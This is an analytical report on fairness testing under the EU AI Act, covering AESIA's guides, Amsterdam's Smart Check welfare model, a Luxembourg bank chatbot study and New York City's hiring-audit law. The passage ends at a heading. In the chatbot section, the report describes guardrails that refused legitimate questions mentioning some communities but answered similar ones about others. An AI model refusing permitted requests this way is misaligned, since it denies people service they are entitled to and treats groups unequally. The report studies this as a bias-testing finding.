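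A "small delta" can also mean different things, depending on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or relative terms. If a promotion system recommends 21 of 140 eligible men and 6 of 60 eligible women, the rates are 15 and 10 percent. The gap is only five points, but a woman's chance of a recommendation is a third lower than a man's. With so few people, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in women's favour to 15 in men's. The data guide calls for tests on a "statistically significant scale" but doesn't explain how many people that takes.

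The promotion example does contain numerical thresholds, but they concern the completeness of employee records. AESIA's sample report requires at least 90 percent of records to include a starting date, an employment status and a leaving date, and the invented company passes with between 92 and 98 percent. The threshold for leaving dates makes no sense, because the guide explains that only former employees have one. The company could pass only if at least 90 percent of the people in its records had left. AESIA stresses that its examples are illustrative, and a provider should not copy the numbers.

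### The promotion system on paper

The promotion system appears several times in the guides, and its details show how many decisions about groups a developer makes without noticing. To train the system, each past employee has to be marked as deserving promotion or not. In AESIA's example, the company's data scientists do this using criteria agreed with the human resources department. Any accuracy figure for women would therefore measure how often the system agrees with the data scientists about women. An annex recommends having several experts assess the same cases, or using double-blind reviews, which would at least show where the experts disagree.

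The company then splits its staff. For factory workers, it uses the number of parts they process, and for office workers, the volume of business they manage, so it trains two separate models. AESIA presents this as a way to handle missing data. It also affects the test for bias, as an invented workforce of 1,000 shows:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Factory model | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
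| Office model | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Whole company | 45 of 500 (9%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

Each model treats men and women alike, but across the company men are one and a half times as likely as women to be recommended. The data guide explains this pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, using death rates at two hospitals, but doesn't apply it to its own promotion system. The company should report all three comparisons and explain why the office model recommends fewer people.

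Under point 2(b) of Annex IV, the provider must also record its assumptions about people. In the documentation guide's example, the promotion system analyses written appraisals by counting positive words such as "good", "correct" and "efficient". That is a proper assumption to record, but AESIA does not ask whether managers use these words equally often for men and women who do equally good work. If they don't, the scores will reflect that difference.

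The guide is better on trade-offs. For a system that awards social benefits, the developers accept slightly more false positives to avoid wrongly refusing families in need. AESIA wants the file to explain which requirements conflict, why the provider had to compromise, how the compromise works and its consequences. An authority could learn a lot from such a record, especially if the provider also stated which families are still most likely to be wrongly refused.

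On accuracy by group, the guide mostly repeats the Act. It reprints the clause from point 3 of Annex IV, then asks for minimum acceptable values for accuracy without naming any groups or explaining how to report them. An earlier passage, which summarises the separate guide on accuracy, goes further and says the provider should test for biases that reduce accuracy for people who may face discrimination, using the same metrics as for the system as a whole. This gives "degrees of accuracy" a workable meaning, because a vendor that advertises its overall true positive rate would also have to calculate that rate for women and for men.

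AESIA's data guide lists separate decision thresholds and separate models for each group among its suggested remedies, but it doesn't include the legal warning they need. In a promotion system, applying either technique by sex could be direct discrimination. EU law permits some positive action, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. The guide takes these techniques from an international report, where there was no reason to discuss that judgment.

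### What deployers should learn

The guides treat the instructions for use in three different ways. In a section headed "impact on people", AESIA's *Guía transparencia* (2025) interprets Article 13(3)(b)(v) as a duty to guarantee that a system takes no unfair actions when its decisions concern people. It recommends analysing the data for fairness, examining results from the general to the particular, and using counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision. The section does not recommend that the provider give deployers a performance figure for any group.

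This turns a duty to disclose performance into a duty to be fair. That goes beyond the Act, because no provider can guarantee that its system will never act unfairly. It also falls short of the Act, because a provider could carry out every one of these measures and still not tell its customer about a known gap. For example, a family might learn from a counterfactual explanation that it would have received aid if its income had been lower, but the welfare office would not learn from it that the system wrongly refuses single parents three times as often as couples.

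The documentation guide comes closer, as it says the instructions should cover accuracy, possible biases and their risks, and, where relevant, the potential harms and benefits for "certain demographic groups". A provider could meet all of this without giving any figures, for example by warning that results may vary with age.

The most demanding answer is near the end of the data guide's annex on treating bias, where AESIA recommends that the people who use a system, such as recruiters, know its limitations. It suggests a document showing how false positives and false negatives are distributed across populations. Earlier in the annex, AESIA calls for results by subgroup and for combinations such as ethnic origin and sex. An employer needs these figures, but a vendor that reads only the transparency guide's section on this clause will not learn that AESIA recommends them.

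### Medical devices

Device law already requires makers of medical devices to support their claims with clinical evidence. MDCG 2025-6 (2025), a joint question-and-answer document from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, treats device law and the AI Act as complementary. Under Article 11(2) of the AI Act, a manufacturer can keep a single technical file, but the file has to satisfy both sets of rules.

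Medical device law is more exact than the AI Act about the size and make-up of a test. Under Annex XV of the Medical Device Regulation, the plan for a clinical investigation must justify its statistical approach, including a sample size calculation where applicable, and address how well the participants represent the device's intended patients. The AI Act contains no comparable requirements for a vendor of CV-screening software.

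Clinical evidence does not necessarily show how a device performs for each group. Suppose an AI system detects 180 of 200 skin cancers in a study (90 percent), including 166 of 180 on light skin (92 percent) and 14 of 20 on dark skin (70 percent). The study may well support the 90 percent claim, but Annex IV of the AI Act also requires the 70 percent figure. A careful manufacturer would give that figure with its 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 85 percent.

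The Spanish data guide includes a medical example, a smart insulin pump that uses blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. Its developers find oxygen hard to measure, so they estimate it from other readings. AESIA assumes that the estimate is very precise and does not consider whether it is equally precise for all patients. This matters because common optical sensors overestimate oxygen levels more often in people with dark skin. A pump with similar errors would treat those patients worse even if its training data contained the right share of every group.

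Article 2(13), added by the Omnibus, creates a power to limit AI Act requirements that overlap with those of product legislation. Using it could spare manufacturers from describing the same risk in two formats. The effect on group-specific performance depends on what counts as an overlap. If "clinical performance" and "accuracy for specific groups" counted as the same subject, the maker of the skin cancer system might no longer have to record the 70 percent figure. A limit would be harmless only where device law already requires the same results for the same groups.

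### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on data, documentation, instructions and accuracy. The Commission first addressed when a system is high-risk under Article 6, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The draft has one part on general principles, one on regulated products and one on the uses in Annex III, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk.

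The company with the promotion system could use the draft to check that its product is high-risk, though there is little doubt of that because Annex III lists decisions on promotion. The draft doesn't cover which groups to test or how large a gap is acceptable, because the Commission left the requirements to later guidelines. Since the May draft was for consultation, a provider should check for a newer version before relying on its examples.

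If the Commission's working group builds the later guidelines on the Spanish guides, it will have to choose between their conflicting answers. The suggestion that users should see how errors are distributed across populations would give "when appropriate" in Article 13 some practical meaning. The definition of bias as imbalance would be a poor one to keep, because it doesn't cover label bias.

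## Amsterdam and a Luxembourg bank: teams that chose their own tests

Some organisations have chosen their own groups and fairness metrics without waiting for official guidance. Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. More recently, a Luxembourg bank worked with researchers to test its customer chatbot.

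### A model for selecting investigations

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and can refer it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

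Bias was an obvious concern because a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

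Lighthouse Reports' technical account of the investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, points to problems in the training data. The labels recorded whether staff had found an application "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled this way, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries in their ordinary work.

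### What the city counted as bias

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) reproduces a decision tree from the University of Chicago for choosing a metric. The tree separates systems that help the people they select from systems that may hurt them. For a harmful intervention such as a fraud investigation, it focuses on false positives and offers three ways to compare them. A team can divide the number of people wrongly flagged in a group by the number of people in the group (the false positive share), the number flagged (the false discovery rate, which is 100 percent minus precision) or the number who should not have been flagged (the false positive rate).

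Amsterdam chose the false positive share for Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials considered what happens to people investigated without cause and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model. The accuracy row follows from the other four.

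| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 60% | 58% |

The model was clearly worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures. It was worse for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong. Accuracy was nearly the same for both groups.

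The figures also imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in the test and 60 percent of the others had the label "investigation-worthy". That difference affects the city's metric:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − share of the group labelled investigation-worthy)

If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15 percent, the false positive rate would have been 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants whose papers were in order, non-Dutch applicants would still have been almost a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. Like other error metrics, the false positive share also depends on the labels, so the test would miss any non-Dutch applicants whom staff had wrongly labelled as worth investigating.

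The city's choice was still defensible. The measure it chose captures how much unjustified suspicion falls on a community as a whole, which is close to what went wrong in the childcare scandal. The handbook also gives a practical advantage. A team needs only the number of false positives and the size of each group, which helps because it often knows little about the people a system did not flag.

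Data scientists on another City of Amsterdam team used the same tree to test a model that helps staff prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals, but reached a different answer. They also treated investigations as harmful, but chose the false positive rate as their main metric so that residents without an illegal rental would have the same chance of a wrongful investigation whatever their group. The choice of metric can substantially change the measured disparity. For the original Smart Check, the ratio between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants was 1.3 on the false positive share and 1.7 on the false positive rate.

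### Which groups it tested

The handbook lists 20 protected characteristics, including nationality, sex, disability, language and income. The city does not record all of them, often for good reason, so it could not test for them all. At the journalists' request, it broke down its results by sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western nationality and two kinds of parenthood. The holiday-rental team had already warned that any definition of "Western" countries is debatable.

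The city's bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. The journalists did, and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents. Parenthood is not on the Charter's list of protected grounds, but wrongly flagging parents more often can amount to indirect sex discrimination if most of those affected are women.

### Before and after reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

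The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and among the rest they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. On the test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal.

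The developers corrected only for nationality. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children grew. So did the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The impossibility results apply to models that make mistakes, and a team that cannot satisfy every metric can still improve on several. A model without errors would have closed the gaps in both error rates and narrowed the gap in flagging from 18 percentage points to 13. Better labels and more informative data might therefore have reduced gaps that reweighting could not.

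The test results persuaded the project team to continue. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had both approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had not approved it. The city dropped age and some other variables in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

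Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. He wrote to officials that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for migrant women might leave those in certain postcodes worse off. The published breakdowns cover one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show whether he was right.

### The live pilot

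In mid-2023, the city screened nearly 1,600 new applications with the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table compares the direction of the errors at each stage.

| More often wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | Original model, tests | Reweighted model, tests | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or non-Dutch applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
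| Men or women | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess to a cut-off that was too low, which would have been easy to raise. More than half of the cases the developers used to train the model needed investigation, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants.

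It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, because a pilot of this size leaves wide margins of error. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 160 of 800 women and 131 of 800 men. Women would be 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two rates would run from roughly zero to 7 percentage points. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. The city could not check whether caseworkers would have made the same errors, because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot.

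The team had no agreed external standard for deciding whether the gaps were too large. The holiday-rental team had accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, a range it derived from the American four-fifths rule. The ratio between women and men in the pilot was 1.22, which would have passed that test. The handbook advises teams to set their own threshold for each use.

De Koning, the project manager, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

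After stopping the pilot, the city went back to screening by caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that their screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

### What an Annex IV file would have contained

A similar system would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, because a public authority would use it to help assess eligibility for benefits. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check, stresses that the model only advised staff, but an advisory role would not exempt a system that profiles people. The city built the model for its own use, so it would have been both provider and deployer. The table shows which of the figures given above would have been required in the model's technical documentation under Annex IV.

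| Figure | Required? |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Yes |
| Accuracy for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Yes, if the city treated them as relevant groups |
| False positive share by group | Yes, as the city's chosen metric for discriminatory impacts |
| False positive rate, false discovery rate and share flagged | Only if the city had calculated them |
| Results before reweighting | Probably, since the file must include all test reports |
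| Results for parents or for migrant women | Only if the city had chosen to test those groups |
| Caseworkers' errors by group | No |
| Results of the pilot | Probably, since the city would have to keep the file up to date |

On the narrow reading of "degrees of accuracy", the city could have reported accuracy of 60 percent for Dutch applicants and 58 percent for non-Dutch applicants. An authority that saw only those two numbers would have concluded that the model performed about equally poorly for both groups. It would not have learned that, among applicants who needed no investigation, the model flagged 26 percent of the Dutch and 44 percent of the non-Dutch.

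The Act does not require a comparison with caseworkers, which is a weakness. A gap of 14 percent between men and women means something different if the existing process has a gap in the other direction. A vendor often cannot supply this comparison, because only its customers have the records, but a public body that builds its own system can.

Authorities would receive the file, but the public might learn much less. The city claims in its register entry that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics", but gives no figures. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. The entry still includes this claim and does not mention that the bias had reversed.

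The figures became public because Lighthouse Reports filed a records request in January 2023 and the city cooperated. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. An auditor could work the same way under Article 4a. However, the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its earlier bias report, though not enough to change the conclusions.

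### A chatbot that refused some customers

Smart Check sorted people into two categories, so its developers could count errors. A chatbot produces text, so a team has to decide what an error is before it can compare groups. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) tested Berry, a language-model chatbot that answers customers of Banque Internationale à Luxembourg. The bank serves people in at least three languages and wanted to know whether they all received equally good service.

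The researchers began with seven sensitive categories, such as country of origin. In a workshop, the customer service team helped them map these categories to the questions clients ask, such as those about credit cards or access to credit. The list grew to eleven categories, each divided into communities such as young people and the elderly. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that neither the legal text nor the technical literature alone would have produced this list, because the relevant groups also depend on who the customers are.

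The customer service team then drafted more than 100 test questions in English, French and German, and the researchers used them to run thousands of tests. The researchers first had to adapt their software because it could not process the chatbot's replies automatically.

They found no openly discriminatory answers, which they attribute to the chatbot's guardrails, the mechanisms that block inappropriate content. But the guardrails also blocked some legitimate questions that mentioned one community while letting through questions with much the same meaning about another. For instance, a customer might get an answer about opening an account for a relative from one country but be refused when asking about a relative from another.

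The researchers discovered the refusals by accident, using a configuration designed for another purpose. They now recommend that bias tests measure the behaviour of safety mechanisms separately. A test that looks only for offensive or discriminatory content can easily miss refusals, because they contain none.

A refusal rate would be a natural measure. If the chatbot refused 12 of 200 legitimate questions about one community and 2 of 200 about another, the rates would be 6 and 1 percent. Refusal rates also fit the Act's definition of performance, since a chatbot that refuses a legitimate question fails in its intended purpose. Buscemi and colleagues publish no such rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. The bank decided to adapt the chatbot to block fewer legitimate requests, but the study includes no results after the change.

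Testing with invented questions, like testing with invented CVs, avoids using sensitive data but misses some indirect disadvantages. For example, it reveals little about customers who never mention their origin but write in imperfect French.

Buscemi and colleagues note that whether the Act's high-risk rules apply to Berry depends on how it is classified. A chatbot that only explains how to apply for a credit card would probably not be high-risk. The bank's tests by group would then be voluntary under the AI Act, although discrimination law would still apply. Adding a feature that asks about a customer's income and assesses whether they can repay a loan would make the chatbot high-risk, because Annex III covers creditworthiness. The test reports would then belong in the technical documentation.

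### What came from the law and what came from elsewhere

Amsterdam finished its tests before the Act was final, so its teams had no such law to interpret and borrowed from other sources. The list of metrics to choose from came from Chicago, the reweighting method from academic research, and the holiday-rental team's limits from American employment practice. The handbook lists 20 characteristics as protected under Dutch and EU law, including income, which the EU equality directives do not cover. In Luxembourg, the additional categories came from working with staff who talk to customers every day.

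A team that starts from the Act can infer more about procedure. It has to consider the groups it intends the system to be used on, set its metrics and thresholds before testing, and keep the reports. It cannot infer from the Act which errors to compare or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the Commission's AI Office, write that there is no consensus on what threshold for bias would count as compliance in a given context. They expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgement and want assessors to record their reasoning so that later standards can draw on it.

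Researchers have tried to close this gap with checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the high-risk rules into eleven requirements. Seven follow the principles in the 2019 ethics guidelines, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. For each requirement, the checklist gives methods and classes them as controls, which examine an organisation's procedures, or tests, which measure how a system behaves. It also states whether each method concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

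The checklist includes tests for calibration, or whether a model's scores match how often it is right, and for drift, a change in the incoming data that can make a model unreliable. Either test might have shown the Amsterdam team that a model trained mostly on cases worth investigating would flag too many ordinary applicants. The Act mentions neither test, and the checklist takes both from an audit manual by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors.

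A provider that uses such a checklist should therefore cite the Act for the duty and the other source for the method. Completing the checklist does not prove compliance, since it is, by its own description, neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Its example is a system from the car industry, where fairness between groups is less central than in hiring or welfare. A provider can also satisfy many of the controls with a written procedure that contains no results for any group.

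Teams that borrow terms also need to check how they are defined. The Amsterdam handbook gives the formula for the selection rate but calls it "positive predictive value", which normally means precision. A team that looked up the name and ignored the formula would measure precision instead of the selection rate.

### How typical these teams are

Amsterdam and the Luxembourg bank are probably more careful than most organisations. Amsterdam had its own data scientists and a handbook, the bank had help from a research institute, and both let outsiders examine their systems. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency, CNAF, had never audited its model for bias. The Amsterdam and Luxembourg cases show that a correction can work in tests and fail in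 use, and that a first list of groups can be too short, but not how often either happens.

Money also limits testing. In a second pilot that Buscemi and colleagues describe in *MARLA*, an Italian start-up had to pay all the computing costs of testing its compliance software, which restricted the size of the tests.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader but less detailed picture, based on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Twelve raised the risk of embedded bias, and six said that systematic bias testing was lacking. Six mentioned too little time or money to test for bias and mitigate it. Eleven mentioned a lack of AI-specific standards, and five mentioned confusion about how the Act affected them. Ten said they had to trust other companies' compliance blindly.

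These numbers are counts of people who raised a subject, so the others did not necessarily disagree. Even if the sample had been random, 6 out of 15 would be compatible with anything from 20 to 64 percent of the profession. The researchers recruited through their own networks, so the sample was not random. It also included no machine learning engineers, who would usually run the tests.

For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners and analysed the problem mainly from an American perspective. The practitioners described a patchwork in which, without formal oversight, individual teams or companies decide for themselves what fairness means. Deadlines and budgets then weaken projects' initial good intentions. Several of the nine thought that common benchmarks like those they associated with the AI Act would bring consistency. The Act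 would not bring that consistency on fairness, because a European team still has to choose its own metric.

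## New York City's hiring law: a rule that fixes the measure

New York City has written a fairness metric into law. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has, within the past year, compared the software's selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish the results. The law's record helps show what the EU might have gained by naming a metric in the AI Act.

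### What employers must audit and publish

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the tools it covers. A tool is covered if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to score, classify, recommend or rank people, and the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Software that only transcribes interviews is not covered. DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes software that only searches for people to invite to apply.

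The employer or employment agency must have the tool audited, although the vendor may arrange the audit. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The categories come from a form on which larger American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The form lists two sexes and seven categories of race or ethnicity, which combine into 14 intersectional groups.

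Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website. The summary must give the source of the data, the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown and, for each category, the number of applicants, the selection rate and a figure called the impact ratio. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

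### The impact ratio and the four-fifths benchmark

The impact ratio compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

For the hiring tool that shortlists 50 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B, group B's ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and half of each group scores above the median, but 16 of the 20 highest scorers are from group A. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only those 20 people, an applicant from group B is a quarter as likely to get an interview as one from group A.

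The four-fifths benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a disadvantage that the employer may have to justify. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the benchmark as a rule of thumb, since a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether an employer discriminated.

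Sample size also matters. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) count a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant (a test statistic of at least 1.96). With 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, the statistic for the hiring tool is about 3.0, so it shows adverse impact. With a quarter as many applicants, the ratio would still be 0.76, but the statistic would be 1.5 and the gap could be due to chance.

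Local Law 144 requires the ratio but sets no pass mark. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. In one of the agency's worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let an employer with that result keep using the tool as long as it published the figure.

### What the ratio leaves out

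The impact ratio does not measure errors. The hiring tool finds 80 percent of the suitable applicants in both groups, but the published audit would show only the ratio of 0.76. The vendor could raise the ratio to a perfect 1.00 by shortlisting half of group B at random. On average, that would select 30 of the group's 60 suitable applicants and 70 unsuitable ones, so the true positive rate for group B would fall from 80 to 50 percent.

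The ratio also compares only favourable results. If an early filter lets through 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the benchmark, but the filter rejects people in the second group four times as often.

A New York audit has to cover race but not age or disability. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which a Black applicant alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software because of his race, age and disability. Wright and colleagues note that the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

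An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In DCWP's first worked example, with 2,571 applicants, the only intersectional ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.79. That group has only 17 applicants, so the auditor could omit its ratio. This makes good statistical sense, because one more successful applicant from the group would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But the limit is a percentage, so in a data set of a million applicants the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000. The summary must still give the omitted category's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can work out the ratio themselves.

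The calculation also excludes people who do not state their sex or race, and the agency does not allow auditors to infer the missing information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The agency has not defined "statistically significant", and there are no quality requirements for the test data.

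### One average for many jobs

Employers can share an audit that pools data from several companies, even if the companies hire for different kinds of job. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own data. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide bias in particular jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, both groups have an overall selection rate of 50 percent and a ratio of 1.00, even though the group selected less often in each job has a ratio of 0.67 there.

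Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in real data. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. The table compares the pooled results with results for individual positions, counting only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The last column corrects for false alarms from running hundreds of tests.

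| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 75 of 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 136 of 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 46 of 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 17 of 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, yet about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Race was not recorded for about 60 percent of applicants, but the figures are still strong evidence that a single ratio for a whole product can miss the disadvantage applicants face for a particular job.

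### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tested compliance in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates. They had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
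|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 373 employers without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided the law did not cover theirs. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

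The definition makes that answer easy to give. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One weights the score at 40 percent and two other criteria at 30 percent each, so it must have the tool audited. The other weights the score at 30 percent and two other criteria at 35 percent each. It needs no audit as long as it does not use the score to overrule other conclusions, although a low score can still keep an applicant from getting the job.

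Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below the 0.8 benchmark, and employers had omitted a further 20 percent of ratios under the 2 percent rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the benchmark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers had an obvious motive to do so, because a fine for a missing audit may cost less than a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence.

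### The state audit and what followed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

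The 32 companies came from lists of companies that had already published an audit, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review could therefore find faults in published audits, but it could not show how many employers should have published one and didn't.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, although applicants who have never been told about a tool are unlikely to complain about it.

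Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who became DCWP's commissioner around January 2026, has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The measure itself appears unchanged, since DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still lists the 2023 rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

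Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Employers that publish a low ratio may therefore have less to fear from federal investigators, but applicants can still sue.

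### Would a fixed ratio suit the EU?

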